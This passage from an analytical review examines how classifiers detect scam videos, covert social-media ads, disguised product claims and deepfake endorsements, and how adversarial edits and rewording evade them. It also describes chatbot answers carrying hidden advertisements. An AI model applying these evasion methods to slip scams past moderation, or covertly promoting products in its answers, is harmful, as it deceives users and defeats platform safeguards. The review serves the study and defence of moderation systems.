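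When given the title and description along with the frames, the model caught 45 more scams but flagged 55 more honest videos, so F1 rose by only one point. Training on reasons added another 2.3 points, mainly by reducing false alarms. Kulsum and colleagues didn't train a frames-only model with reasons, so it isn't clear how much of the final score depends on using both text and frames.

VidScamNet flagged 6.8% of the honest videos. If 1% of the items it reviewed were deceptive, as in the earlier example of a million ads, about 12% of the items it flagged would be deceptive.

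Because of the mix of videos, a classifier could also score well just by recognizing those about cryptocurrency. Of the 449 test scams, 339 come from the cryptocurrency collection, which contains at most 41 honest videos. A rule that flagged everything from that collection and nothing else would have an F1 of at least 81.8%, close to VidScamNet's score. Although a model has no access to the collection labels, it can easily detect that a video is about crypto trading. Separate results for each collection would show whether VidScamNet learned to recognize fraud or partly learned to recognize a topic.

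An earlier text classifier, CryptoScamHunter, labeled the videos in the cryptocurrency collection as scams based on their titles and descriptions, so scams with harmless-looking text are probably underrepresented. When Kulsum and colleagues ran CryptoScamHunter on their test set, it caught only 31% of the scams. They attribute this to the wider range of scams in their data, but that can't be the whole explanation, because CryptoScamHunter had supposedly labeled three quarters of those scams in the first place.

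The researchers then ran VidScamNet on 6,374 videos found by searching YouTube for scam-related terms, and it flagged 1,864. They checked 50 flagged and 50 unflagged videos, and found 3 false alarms and 4 missed scams. They calculated a recall of 92% from this sample, but that treats the two groups as equally large. VidScamNet left 4,510 videos unflagged, and if 8% of those were scams, as in the sample, its recall was about 83%. With only 50 unflagged videos checked, the true figure could be considerably higher or lower. YouTube has since removed 316 of the flagged videos. This gives some support to the model's classifications, though the researchers had reported the scams they found to YouTube, which may have prompted some removals.

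### One hundred altered scams

To test robustness, Kulsum and colleagues altered 100 scam videos from the test set. In the text, they replaced letters with similar-looking symbols or made small edits meant to preserve the meaning. They added random noise to the frames, rotated them or blurred them.

BERT, given only titles and descriptions, lost 33% of its accuracy to character substitution and 15% to the other text edits. The frames-only model lost 3% to noise, 5% to rotation and 30% to blur. VidScamNet, which uses both text and frames, lost 1% when the text changed and at most 3% when the frames changed.

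In their abstract, Kulsum and colleagues compare VidScamNet's losses with losses of 12% to 38% for "modality-specific models". That range comes from three older types of classifier that read only titles and descriptions. It leaves out the frames-only model, which did nearly as well as VidScamNet under noise and rotation.

The comparison with BERT is also limited evidence that combining text and video helps, because BERT and VidScamNet differ in more than their inputs. VidScamNet contains a language model with billions of parameters, which may recognize words with disguised letters even without the video. The researchers would have needed to test LLaVA-Video on text alone to separate the effect of the video from that of the language model. The blur result is better evidence for using both, since the same base model lost 30% with frames alone and at most 3% with frames and text.

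All 100 videos were scams, so accuracy in this test is just recall. A model that flagged every video would score 100% before and after any alteration. The test therefore can't show whether altered text or frames also caused VidScamNet to flag more honest videos. That could easily happen with disguised letters, which are a common sign of a scam. A model that learned to treat them as evidence of a scam would catch more scams but might also flag honest videos that use decorative characters. The sample is also small, so a 1% loss is about one video, although sampling error couldn't plausibly turn that into a 30% loss.

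The larger gap is that the test doesn't show how well VidScamNet would withstand someone trying to fool it. Kulsum and colleagues altered either the text or the frames, never both at once, and used generic edits rather than an attack optimized against the combined model. Some of the edits would make little sense for a scammer, since blurring a video also makes its links and QR codes harder to read. The test does show that VidScamNet can tolerate damage to one input.

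### Attacks that carried over from another model

In *Adversarial Evaluation of Multimodal Models under Realistic Gray Box Assumptions*, Evtimov, Howes and colleagues (2020) measured how much difference it makes when the attacker optimizes, using six classifiers that judged whether memes were hateful. The classifiers combined text and pictures in several ways, including averaging their vectors, joining the vectors end to end and feeding both text and pictures into one transformer.

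Their results are flip rates, the share of correctly judged memes that a classifier got wrong after the attack. The most relevant attacker had the classifier's training data but not the classifier itself. This attacker trained a similar model, optimized altered memes to fool it, and then tried them on the target. Altering only the picture flipped 44% of correct decisions on average, and altering only the text flipped 16% to 19%. When the attacker altered both, the flip rate reached 73% for a classifier that joined the vectors end to end and 67% for one of the transformers.

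Random noise of the same size as the optimized image changes flipped only 5% to 8% of classifications. An attacker with full access to the classifier could flip 98% when the image encoder had been trained along with the rest of the model. A small loss under random noise, such as the frames-only YouTube model's 3%, is therefore weak evidence of how a model would do against an optimized attack.

The meme classifiers were right about only 59% to 63% of unaltered memes. Many of their correct decisions must have been close calls, which probably made them easier to fool. Evtimov and colleagues relied on limiting the size of their edits to keep the memes' meaning intact, and report no test with human readers.

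Under attacks on one modality, the fusion designs failed at similar rates, so their results don't favor any particular kind of fusion. The choice of image encoder mattered more, because some classifiers used a public object detector without retraining it. An attacker with access to only that detector could flip 45% of correct decisions by altering the picture from a hateful meme so that it looked to the detector like the picture from a harmless one.

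### Detectors that mostly judged the picture

Chen, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Is Multi-Modal Necessarily Better?*, attacked five fake-news detectors on posts from Twitter and its Chinese counterpart Weibo. All five used the same image encoder, which anyone could download. Without an attack, every detector was more than 70% accurate. Small optimized changes to the pictures cut their accuracy to about 30%, worse than random guessing, while attacks on the text lowered it by less than 10 percentage points.

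The researchers then swapped text and pictures between posts about the same event to find the reason. Changing the text made little difference, but giving fake posts the pictures from real ones lowered accuracy on the fake posts to 6.44%. The detectors relied mostly on the pictures, even though they also received the text. A scammer could exploit the same weakness in an ad-credibility classifier by using a picture from an honest ad.

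Chen and colleagues report that attacking both the text and the image worked better than attacking only one. In one example, a detector caught a fake post when either the picture or the text was changed, but missed it when both were. It is hard to tell from their figures how much the joint attack adds, because they report accuracy near 40% in an overview that includes joint attacks, but near 30% in a separate experiment that altered only pictures.

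The oldest of the five detectors was slightly less accurate than the others but the most robust. Chen and colleagues attribute this to its attention mechanism, which uses the text to weight different parts of the picture. Evtimov and colleagues, by contrast, found that the type of fusion hardly mattered. One detector in one comparison can't settle the disagreement, but the result suggests that a model may gain more from relating text to pictures than from simply having both.

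### Extra text beside an untouched picture

*Robustness of Fusion-based Multimodal Classifiers to Cross-Modal Content Dilutions* (2022) studied an attack that adds text to a post and leaves the original text and picture intact. The researchers wanted the added text to look like something the post's author might have written. A language model writes it around keywords from the post and the names of prominent objects in the picture. They trained that model to produce relevant text that also makes the classifier choose the wrong category.

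On Twitter posts about disasters, which the classifier sorted into five categories such as damage to infrastructure, F1 fell from 73.4% to 56.4%. On Reddit posts sorted by sentiment, it fell from 79.3% to 61.4%. The images were unchanged, but they could have done little to help the disaster classifier, which relied mostly on text. On that task, a text-only model had an F1 of 71.3%, an image-only model 42.9% and the combined model 73.4%. The fake-news detectors, by contrast, relied mostly on images.

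The researchers also added text from an ordinary language model that they had trained on similar posts but not against the classifier. This cut F1 on the disaster posts to 62.8%, nearly two thirds of the full drop. Repeating keywords from the text and picture had little effect.

The additions lengthened the average disaster post from 12 words to about 50, though cutting them to around 20 words barely weakened the attack. People rated the diluted posts almost as realistic as the originals, at 3.38 against 3.61 on a five-point scale. But the researchers didn't ask whether the posts still belonged in the same category. An ad that surrounds a false claim with accurate statements about the product might still mislead people, or few customers might notice the claim.

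Even simple edits can mislead a model that relies too much on text. Glenski, Ayton and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Deception Detection Model Robustness To Linguistic Variation*, built a model that read tweets and their images and sorted them into trustworthy news, propaganda and disinformation. When they replaced a quarter of the characters or words at random and left the images unchanged, the model made 33% to 38% more errors. The intact images protected this model far less than intact frames seemed to protect VidScamNet.

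### When the other modality can compensate

These results are easier to reconcile with a simple example. Suppose a classifier adds the evidence of fraud in an ad's text, $a_T$, to the evidence in its picture, $a_I$, and flags the ad if the total exceeds a threshold $\tau$. An attacker lowers these two amounts by $d_T$ and $d_I$. The classifier still flags the ad if

$$(a_T - d_T) + (a_I - d_I) > \tau$$

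Let the text and picture each contribute 2 points of evidence, and let the threshold be 1.

| Attack | Text | Picture | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 4 | Flag |
| Remove all evidence from the text | 0 | 2 | 2 | Flag |
| Weaken both by 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | Pass |
| Make the picture look strongly honest | 2 | −2 | 0 | Pass |

Generic edits such as blur mostly remove evidence. If they affect only one modality, the classifier can still rely on the other, which is probably what happened in the YouTube test. Weakening both can fool the classifier even when neither change would be enough alone, as with the fake post that evaded detection only after both changes.

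An optimized attack can not only remove evidence but also turn one modality into evidence of honesty strong enough to outweigh everything else. *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (2022) reports that worst-case changes to one modality defeated standard fusion even when the unchanged modalities could have given the right answer. *On Adversarial Robustness of Large-scale Audio Visual Learning* (2022) presents a theorem that for some inputs, changing only the sound or only the picture will change the combined model's decision. The theorem doesn't give the share of such inputs. *Investigating Vulnerability to Adversarial Examples on Multimodal Data Fusion in Deep Learning* (2020) concluded that extra inputs improve accuracy but not necessarily robustness.

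A second modality is likely to be a better backup for crude scams that repeat the same offer in both text and image than for ads whose deception depends on how the parts fit together. In 103 of the 120 annotated YouTube scams, both the text and the frames had signs of a scam, so each could serve as a backup for the other. The meme dataset, by contrast, includes hateful memes paired with harmless versions made by replacing the picture and keeping the text. Only the picture distinguishes the two versions, so a classifier that loses it can't tell them apart. The hypothetical capsule ad also misleads only as a whole.

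There is still a good case for giving a classifier every modality. A scammer who removes the offer from the caption must convey it to customers through the picture, the speech or the landing page, where a text-only classifier misses it. Many scammers may also only disguise a few words, and a classifier that combines modalities can still catch their ads. But an advertiser controls the whole ad, and once changing the caption stops working, the obvious next step is to change the picture too. A test that alters only one modality doesn't cover this case.

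A platform could get a firmer guarantee by using separate text and picture classifiers and rejecting an ad if either one flags it. Changing the text then couldn't hide a scam that the picture classifier catches. But this would combine the two classifiers' false alarms. In the YouTube test, BERT flagged 155 honest videos and the frames-only model flagged 112, so together they would flag between 155 and 267, or 8% to 14% of the honest videos, compared with 7% for VidScamNet. An attacker trying to get an honest ad rejected would also need to fool only one classifier. And neither classifier could detect a deception that is apparent only from the text and picture together.

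### Scam pages with both inputs altered

King, Ozen and colleagues (2025) came closer to a realistic test of fusion in *PP3D*. They built a browser extension that detects pages with fake virus warnings, fake downloads, bogus lotteries and similar tricks. Scam ads can lead to such pages, so the task resembles checking a landing page. The model takes a screenshot, extracts the visible text with character recognition, and combines the image and text vectors before classifying the page.

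King and colleagues altered both inputs together at five levels of severity. They set the model's threshold to keep false alarms at 1% of honest pages. The model detected all unaltered scam pages and 96.8% of those altered at the mildest level. Detection fell to 56.4% at the fourth level, where they judged the image noise only slightly noticeable, and to 4.0% at the fifth, where the noise was clearly visible.

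The attack on the image used full access to the model's image encoder. For the text, the researchers edited the character recognition software's output directly, imitating mistakes that other researchers had caused, instead of making the software misread an altered page. At the higher levels, these edits reversed or destroyed the meaning of the text. A scammer might not be able to cause such misreadings and fool the image encoder with the same screenshot. The researchers also didn't report separate results for altered text and altered images, so their test shows that a fused model can fail badly but not how much protection fusion gave it.

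Adversarial training helped far more than fusion had. After King and colleagues retrained the model with altered examples from all five levels, it detected at least 98.2% of scam pages at every level, still with 1% false alarms. However, it had trained on these same kinds of alteration, and an attacker could look for others. When Glenski and colleagues altered half of their training examples, the three-way classifier made about as many errors on altered tweets as on unaltered ones. But a classifier for clickbait, hoaxes, satire and conspiracy theories, trained the same way, still made 10% to 36% more errors on altered tweets.

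Stronger image encoders may be a more general remedy. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) found that encoders with large-scale adversarial training on images and text made multimodal models strongly resistant to altered pictures, and that adversarial training of the whole model improved resistance further. This doesn't address advertisers rewriting the text.

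*Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* proposes training a model to detect when one modality doesn't fit with the others and to adjust the fusion in response. It reports better robustness without a loss of accuracy on unaltered inputs. But if an ad has only a picture and a caption, a mismatch doesn't reveal which one the advertiser has altered. Speech or a landing page could help identify it, unless the advertiser has altered those too. Honest ads also often pair a product with a loosely related picture, so a platform couldn't treat every mismatch as suspicious.

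The time and memory a combined model needs may undo some of its benefit. VidScamNet takes about two seconds and 57 gigabytes of memory per video, while BERT takes about a tenth of a second and one gigabyte. Kulsum and colleagues therefore suggest using smaller, faster text models to filter out most harmless videos and sending only the rest to VidScamNet. A scammer would then have to get past only the first stage, as with Google's funnel for LLM review, and BERT's weaker performance under character substitution suggests that disguising the title might be enough. The platform could lower the filter's threshold to let fewer scams through, but it would then have to run VidScamNet on more videos.

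## Covert ads and disguised product claims: CHASM and EVADE

Sellers can get ads past a classifier by changing the message, without blurring video or disguising letters. For example, they can hint at a health benefit that the rules forbid them to claim, or pay someone to recommend the product in what looks like a personal post. Two Chinese datasets test whether models recognize such ads. CHASM covers disguised ads on social media, and EVADE covers disguised product claims in online shops.

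### Ads posing as personal posts

RedNote, known in China as Xiaohongshu, is a social platform with over 120 million daily users, many of whom post about things they have bought. *CHASM* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines a covert ad as a post that promotes a product for money from the brand, looks like ordinary content and doesn't disclose that it is an ad. The deception concerns the author's motive, so every product claim in the post may be true.

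In one illustration, Zheng and colleagues pair an ordinary post about skin toner with a covert ad. The ordinary post compares two toners, one hydrating but sticky and the other light but short-lived. The covert ad calls a toner the best its author has ever used, and when a reader asks about it, the reply gives the brand, a special offer and a place to buy.

Three annotators opened new accounts with no browsing history and saved public posts, including pictures and comments, in September and October 2024. The researchers removed posts that carried a sponsorship label. The final dataset has 4,992 posts, of which 612 are covert ads. Another 1,127 mention products without advertising them, which makes them the hardest to tell apart from the ads.

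Five students who used RedNote for more than an hour a day labeled the posts. One student decided whether a post concerned a product or service, and if it did, three students voted on whether it was a covert ad. On 50 test questions hidden among the posts, this procedure matched the researchers' answers 94% of the time, compared with 78% for a single student.

The students saw only the post and its comments, so they couldn't check whether a brand had paid the author. The labels therefore reflect what experienced users took for an ad. An unpaid enthusiast who writes like a salesperson may be labeled a covert advertiser. The best-disguised ads may also have fooled the students, which is a more serious problem for a test of robustness. Those ads would be labeled as ordinary posts, and a model that missed them would be scored as correct.

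### Catching ads by flagging too much

Zheng and colleagues tested 15 general-purpose models with instructions but no examples (zero-shot), and then with one example of each kind of post. They also fine-tuned two small VLMs, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL2.5-8B, with the same low-rank method used for VidScamNet. They split the data into five parts and tested on each part after training on the others. The last two columns below are calculated from the published rates and scaled to the full dataset.

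| Model | Setup | Precision | Recall | F1 | Covert ads missed (of 612) | Other posts flagged (of 4,380) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Zero-shot | 46.4% | 83.6% | 59.7% | 100 | 591 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Zero-shot | 27.3% | 92.1% | 42.2% | 48 | 1,501 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | With examples | 57.8% | 60.7% | 59.2% | 241 | 271 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Zero-shot | 47.3% | 37.8% | 42.1% | 381 | 258 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Fine-tuned | 78.3% | 73.2% | 75.6% | 164 | 124 |
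| InternVL2.5-8B | Zero-shot | 28.9% | 66.2% | 40.3% | 207 | 997 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | Fine-tuned | 68.1% | 52.0% | 59.0% | 294 | 149 |

GPT-4o has the highest published F1 without fine-tuning, but its lead is doubtful. DeepSeek-V3's zero-shot precision and recall imply an F1 of about 61%, although the paper reports 57.1%. Many of the larger models' recall figures are consistent with a sample of only about 60 covert ads, so small differences between models are weak evidence that one is better.

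The fine-tuned Qwen model's advantage is much larger and comes from fewer false alarms, although it missed more covert ads than GPT-4o did. Zheng and colleagues recommend fine-tuned small models as cheaper and more reliable, which makes sense if a platform wants to avoid punishing honest users. A platform that sends every flag to a human might prefer GPT-4o's higher recall.

Some of the false alarms may come from the instructions, which were to flag any post with persuasive content encouraging shopping. The students' definition also required payment and disguise. A delighted customer's post urging friends to buy a toner fits the instructions but not the definition, so a model could follow its instructions and still get the post wrong. Fine-tuning taught the models the students' standard from examples.

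### Sales pitches in the comments

The researchers also sorted a set of each model's errors by cause. Of GPT-4o's 46 errors, 22 were ordinary posts that it flagged without enough evidence, and 6 of those had nothing to do with a product. Only 6 of the fine-tuned Qwen model's 34 errors were of this kind, and all 6 involved posts about products.

The fine-tuned model's most common mistake, accounting for 12 errors, was overlooking a clue in the comments, such as a shopping link or an invitation to send a private message. It made 2 more errors by overlooking clues in pictures. Another 6 errors concerned the structure of the post. For example, a post that covers several competing brands is less likely to be an ad than one that concentrates on a single brand. The model did significantly worse when the researchers retrained it without comments or without pictures.

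An author can publish a harmless post, wait for it to pass review, and then put the offer in a comment. Zheng and colleagues therefore argue that platforms should judge a post again as its comments change. But anyone can comment, so a competitor could get an honest review flagged by writing a sales pitch under it. Zheng and colleagues also suggest using the author's history and reports from users, neither of which their dataset contains.

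### Product claims that sellers disguise

*EVADE-Bench* (Xu, Yang et al., 2025) covers sellers who know that a claim is forbidden and try to convey it anyway. The dataset contains both misleading wording, such as euphemisms and slang, and technical alterations, such as cropped or partly masked images. It has no unaltered versions for comparison, so it can't show whether a classifier missed a claim because of the disguise.

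The researchers collected 25,380 texts and 48,000 images from e-commerce platforms and removed duplicates and unclear items. They wrote six sets of rules with legal experts, drawing on Chinese advertising law and platform norms.

| Product category | Texts | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Body shaping | 202 | 2,134 |
| Women's health | 211 | 1,295 |
| Height growth | 553 | 3,424 |
| Men's health | 652 | 1,738 |
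| Weight loss | 442 | 1,203 |
| Health supplements | 773 | 4,167 |
| Total | 2,833 | 13,961 |

Language models judged the texts and VLMs judged the images. Many images have words printed on them, so a VLM often has to combine text and picture, even though the benchmark doesn't pair images with separate captions.

A model must name the rules that an item breaks or answer that it breaks none. Xu and colleagues score the answers in two ways. If $C_i$ is the set of rules that the model names for item $i$ and $G_i$ is the correct set, then

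$$\text{full accuracy} = \frac{\#\{i : C_i = G_i\}}{N}, \qquad \text{partial accuracy} = \frac{\#\{i : |C_i \cap G_i| \geq 1\}}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of items, and $\#$ counts those that meet the condition. Full accuracy requires an exact match, while partial accuracy requires only one rule in common. Neither is the same as recall, since a model that rejects a forbidden ad under the wrong rule gets no credit, even though it made the right decision for the platform.

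In the *Single-Violation* task, the model receives only the rules for the item's product category. In the *All-in-One* task, it receives one long prompt covering all six categories, with overlapping rules merged. The average number of possible answers rises from about 5 to 26.

| Model | Input | Single-Violation, partial / full | All-in-One, partial / full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Images | 58.5% / 27.0% | 65.1% / 59.6% |
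| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Images | 58.8% / 23.4% | 63.1% / 56.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Images | 52.4% / 22.1% | 70.4% / 51.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | Texts | 52.7% / 31.6% | 59.6% / 53.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Texts | 54.6% / 25.5% | 58.7% / 50.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Texts | 38.5% / 27.2% | 53.2% / 50.6% |

All of these models date from spring 2025 or earlier. Current ones would probably do better, but more reasoning alone may not be enough. Qwen3-235B, the largest of the Qwen3 language models tested, got 49.8% partial accuracy on the Single-Violation texts when it answered directly and 50.0% when it reasoned first.

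Xu and colleagues found that harmless words around a disguised claim often led VLMs to pass it. In other cases, a model read the words and recognized the picture but failed to connect them to the rule they broke. Models also misread text that sellers had masked or formatted in unusual ways, which is the only one of these problems that better character recognition would help with.

### Rewording the rules

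Nearly every model improved even though it had six times as much text to read and several times as many options to choose from. Full accuracy roughly doubled for most of the models in the table. Xu and colleagues conclude that ambiguity between overlapping rules had limited the models more than prompt length did.

This is plausible, but merging rules also makes the scoring more lenient. Suppose an ad breaks two rules, one against promising a slimmer waist and one against promising a slimmer figure, and the model names only the first. Its answer is partly right but not an exact match. Merging the rules turns the same answer into an exact match, although the model is no better at detecting violations. The researchers could separate the two effects by converting the original answers to the merged categories and scoring them again. Any improvement beyond that would come from the new prompt.

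In EVADE, adding examples of permitted and forbidden content to the merged rules had little consistent effect. GPT-4o's full accuracy rose from 58.1% to 59.6%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 54.5% to 51.9%. In CHASM, adding the main points of the students' guidelines to the prompt made GPT-4o worse, because recall fell from 83.6% to 67.2% while precision rose only from 46.4% to 48.2%. The guidelines list clear signs of promotion, such as purchase links, and a model that treats these signs as requirements will miss ads that lack them.

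Detailed rules can work well when the problem is easier to see. In *Sheep's clothing, wolfish impact*, Roongta, Jose and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini a detailed list of categories of problematic display ads, with keywords for each. Its agreement with human experts on whether an ad was problematic was 0.79, where 1 is perfect. In CHASM, the same model had a zero-shot F1 of only 42.2%. Neither the measures nor the tasks are directly comparable. Roongta and colleagues' categories include exaggerated claims and fake buttons, which are visible in the ad, whereas a covert ad hides its commercial purpose.

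### A claim that neither part makes

A hypothetical ad for a children's breakfast drink has a picture of pencil marks on a door frame, one labeled "September" and another, three centimeters higher, labeled "March". The caption is "Mia, aged eight, has had a glass every morning since September." The picture shows only that a child has grown, and the caption states only what she drinks, but together they suggest that the drink made her taller.

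The ad would defeat the simple classifier from the YouTube discussion, which added the evidence in the text, $a_T$, to the evidence in the picture, $a_I$. To detect the claim, a classifier needs a further term for evidence that exists only in the combination:

$$a_T + a_I + a_{TI} > \tau$$

If the text and picture each contribute 0.2 points and the threshold is 1, the ad passes with a total of 0.4. If their combination adds another 2 points, the total rises to 2.4 and the classifier flags the ad. The classifier can't treat the picture alone as suspicious, because a company that sells pencils could use the same photograph honestly.

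Recognizing the claim doesn't establish whether it is misleading. Classifying the ad requires answering several questions, and the ad contains the evidence for only some of them.

| Question | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|
| How much did the child grow, and when? | The picture |
| When did she start the drink? | The caption |
| Would a parent conclude that the drink caused the growth? | Both parts, plus knowledge of how people read ads |
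| Is three centimeters in six months unusual at age eight? | General knowledge of how children grow |
| Does the drink make children taller? | Trials comparing children who drink it with similar children who don't |
| May the seller advertise it as increasing height? | The platform's policy and the product's legal status |

An eight-year-old typically grows about three centimeters in six months anyway, so the marks are not evidence that the drink works. A good model may account for this, but it has no access to an unpublished trial that the seller might have. A platform can avoid the problem by forbidding all height claims for ordinary foods, true or false. The classifier then has to find the implied claim and identify the product, but it doesn't have to determine whether the claim is true.

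Some outside evidence, such as a domain's reputation, is easier to get. *Paid to Look Like Truth* (Papadogiannakis, Papadopoulos et al., 2026) looked for problematic advertorials, which are landing pages that imitate news articles to sell something. Its system examines the page's structure and separately checks its domain with outside security and reputation services. It flags a page only if both checks find a problem, so it misses misleading pages on domains with good reputations. The system found more than 10,000 instances among 186,000 ad addresses collected over five months. But the reputation of the drink seller's domain wouldn't show whether the drink affects height.

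### The same ad in a different style

CHASM and EVADE measure how well models recognize existing disguises, but neither tests what happens when advertisers change their style. *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles* (Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues, 2026) tests this on ads hidden in the answers of chatbots that search the web. As in CHASM, readers may mistake these ads for neutral advice. The detectors read only text and judge whether an answer contains an ad, not whether the ad is honest.

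The detectors were trained on a public dataset in which language models had inserted ads into real chatbot answers. To test them, Heineking and colleagues kept the user's question, the original answer and the advertised product, and had language models write new ads in four styles. An overt ad promotes the product openly, while a covert one slips it in, perhaps as one option among several. Either can appeal to emotions or give rational reasons. Both the models that had written the original ads and newer ones wrote the new ads. The newer models were also given the original instructions, which made nine new test sets of 1,904 ads each.

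This table gives the share of ads that five of the seven detectors caught when the newer models wrote them.

| Detector | Original test ads | Overt, emotional | Overt, rational | Covert, emotional | Covert, rational |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest (individual words) | 91.4% | 71.1% | 67.4% | 43.1% | 43.0% |
| MiniLM (pairs of sentences) | 93.8% | 93.2% | 80.5% | 71.2% | 62.7% |
| ModernBERT (pairs of sentences) | 97.7% | 99.2% | 94.2% | 90.2% | 80.8% |
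| BERT (each word in context) | 98.3% | 99.1% | 97.3% | 92.6% | 90.5% |
| ModernBERT (each word in context) | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.8% | 98.9% |

The random forest did well on the original ads but missed more than half of the covert ones. Switching to the newer models cut its recall to 72.1% even without a new style. The best detector reads the whole answer and labels each word, or piece of a word, as part of the product's name, the advertiser's name, other advertising text or none of these. Heineking and colleagues suggest that the context helps it detect patterns such as praise attached to a product name.

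To decide whether a detector is robust, they compare the odds of catching an ad, meaning the number caught divided by the number missed. MiniLM caught 1,785 of the original ads and missed 119. It caught 1,355 of the covert emotional ads from the newer models and missed 549:

$$OR = \frac{1355/549}{1785/119} \approx 0.165$$

An odds ratio of 1 would mean no change. With a ratio of 0.165, MiniLM still caught about three quarters as many ads, because an odds ratio compares odds rather than counts. Heineking and colleagues call a detector robust if the change is not statistically significant. By that standard, even the best detector fails on covert ads from the newer models. But it missed only 22 of the emotional ones, compared with 3 of the original ads, a difference that would gain an advertiser almost nothing.

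The best detector may owe some of its success to how Heineking and colleagues made the ads. They told the language models to insert the promotion and leave the rest of the answer unchanged, so a detector could learn to spot a passage that doesn't belong. A chatbot that favored an advertiser throughout its answer would produce no such passage, and the researchers plan to test this case. Their simulated advertisers also never revised an ad after seeing a detector's decision. *EvoHarmBench* (2026) reports that fixed tests substantially understate how vulnerable content moderators are to such adaptive rewriting.

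### Old disguises and local rules

A fixed benchmark contains only disguises that people used before it was collected. Half of CHASM's posts date from September 2024 or later, and none from after October 2024. The fine-tuned Qwen model was trained and tested on posts from this same collection, labeled by the same five students. Its F1 of 75.6% therefore doesn't show how well it would perform a year later, after sellers had learned which phrases led to removal. The random forest's results suggest that performance could drop a lot, though the drop may be smaller for a VLM that reads the whole post.

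The labels also depend on local rules. EVADE follows Chinese advertising law, while Meta lets supplement sellers illustrate the effect of using their product. The same weight-loss picture could therefore break EVADE's rules but not Meta's. CHASM counts only money from a brand as payment, so a platform that also required users to disclose free samples would need different labels. Language also affects the scores. On EVADE's texts, Llama-3.1-70B did about as well as the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, which Xu and colleagues attribute to Llama's limited Chinese. Llama may therefore apply the same rules better in English.

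Xu and colleagues used some of the models they tested to help produce the labels. When any of six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, disagreed with a human label, annotators saw the models' answers and reviewed the item. This probably corrected many human mistakes, but it may also have moved some labels toward the models' answers. Mistakes that the annotators and all six models shared would have stayed in the dataset.

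A platform could make such a benchmark more informative by copying Heineking and colleagues' design. Writers would produce several new versions of each ad the classifier catches, all for the same product, and human readers would confirm that each version still conveys the forbidden claim. The share of those versions that the classifier passed would be an attack success rate, which neither CHASM nor EVADE can provide.

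## Generated pictures and faked endorsements

In September 2024, a Facebook user posted a video in which the retired Brazilian footballer Ronaldo Nazário seemed to recommend a gambling app. The voice, an imitation that didn't match his lip movements, claimed that average players could earn more than a schoolteacher or a bus driver. The download link led to a different game. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation, says in its decision *AI-Manipulated Video Promoting Gambling* that the post had over 600,000 views and more than 50 user reports, and that Meta had apparently accepted it as an ad. Other fake endorsements sell remedies. Puri (2026), in *Mark Cuban Accuses Facebook of Allowing AI Deepfake Scams*, reports that Cuban, an American investor, complained about deepfakes of him promoting fake diabetes treatments. A deepfake is generated or altered media that shows a real person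 saying or doing something they never did.

A platform can check an ad with a forensic detector, which looks for traces left by image generators, or with face matching, which looks for people whom scammers often impersonate. It can also read any provenance data attached to the file, which records how the file was made.

### Traces of generation

A forensic detector is a classifier trained on real and fake media. Generators can leave faint patterns, such as textures that cameras don't produce, a seam around a swapped face or small jumps between frames. For a video, many detectors score a sample of frames separately and average the scores.

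Researchers usually report the AUROC, or AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen fake gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real item:

$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(s(x_{\text{fake}}) > s(x_{\text{real}})\big)$$

A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Open-source detectors often score close to 1 on the research datasets their developers used. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested nine of them on media that people had come across in 2024 and suspected of being fake. Much of it came from users of TrueMedia.org, a free detection service popular with journalists. The first two columns of figures below are averages calculated from the published scores.

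| Medium | AUC on original test data | AUC on media from 2024 | Best open-source accuracy after fine-tuning | Best commercial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.93 | 0.55 | 75% | 78% |
| Audio | 1.00 | 0.51 | 86% | 89% |
| Images | 0.97 | 0.54 | 69% | 82% |

Chandra and colleagues report that detector scores dropped by an average of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, though their published video scores imply a drop of 41%. Because a score of 0.5 is no better than chance, any of these drops removes most of a detector's usefulness.

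Fine-tuning on part of the new collection helped with video and audio but did little for images. *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (2025) counts 1,191 fakes among the collection's 1,950 images, so a detector that labeled every image fake would be 61% accurate. The best commercial image detector missed 29% of the fakes, though 99% of the images it flagged were fake. The audio results are probably too favorable, because when the labelers couldn't trace a suspicious recording to a source, they labeled it fake only if at least two commercial detectors did too.

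People tend to submit media that they find hard to judge, so this collection may be harder to classify than a typical set of ads. But ads often have features that were associated with more errors. Fine-tuned audio detectors were 18% less accurate when music played in the background. Fine-tuned image detectors did 9% worse on pictures with text over them, although that difference was not statistically significant.

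A scammer may be able to erase the traces without a pixel-level attack, because cropping, resizing and recompression all change fine detail. Platforms also routinely recompress what users upload. *LITE* (2026) notes that detectors do markedly worse after social-media compression, and *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites a benchmark in which simple changes in quality defeated most open-source detectors.

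Detectors can also become less accurate when fakes come from newer generators. Richings, Leblanc and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Decay in Deepfake Detection*, built a detector with an AUROC above 99.8% on current fakes, but its recall fell by more than 30% on fakes made with techniques from six months later. Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*, used seven recent video generators to make 2,420 short clips of people speaking, and compared them with 271 real clips. Nine detectors trained on a 2019 dataset scored between 75.6% and 94.3% on an older test collection, but only 44.0% to 69.7% on the new one.

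Retraining the best detector on clips from one of the newer generators raised its AUROC to at least 93% on three of the four commercial generators, but left it at about 70% on the fourth, Kling 3.0. Retraining on another generator's clips lowered its average AUROC. Newer training data can help, but a platform can't know in advance which generators its data will prepare the detector for.

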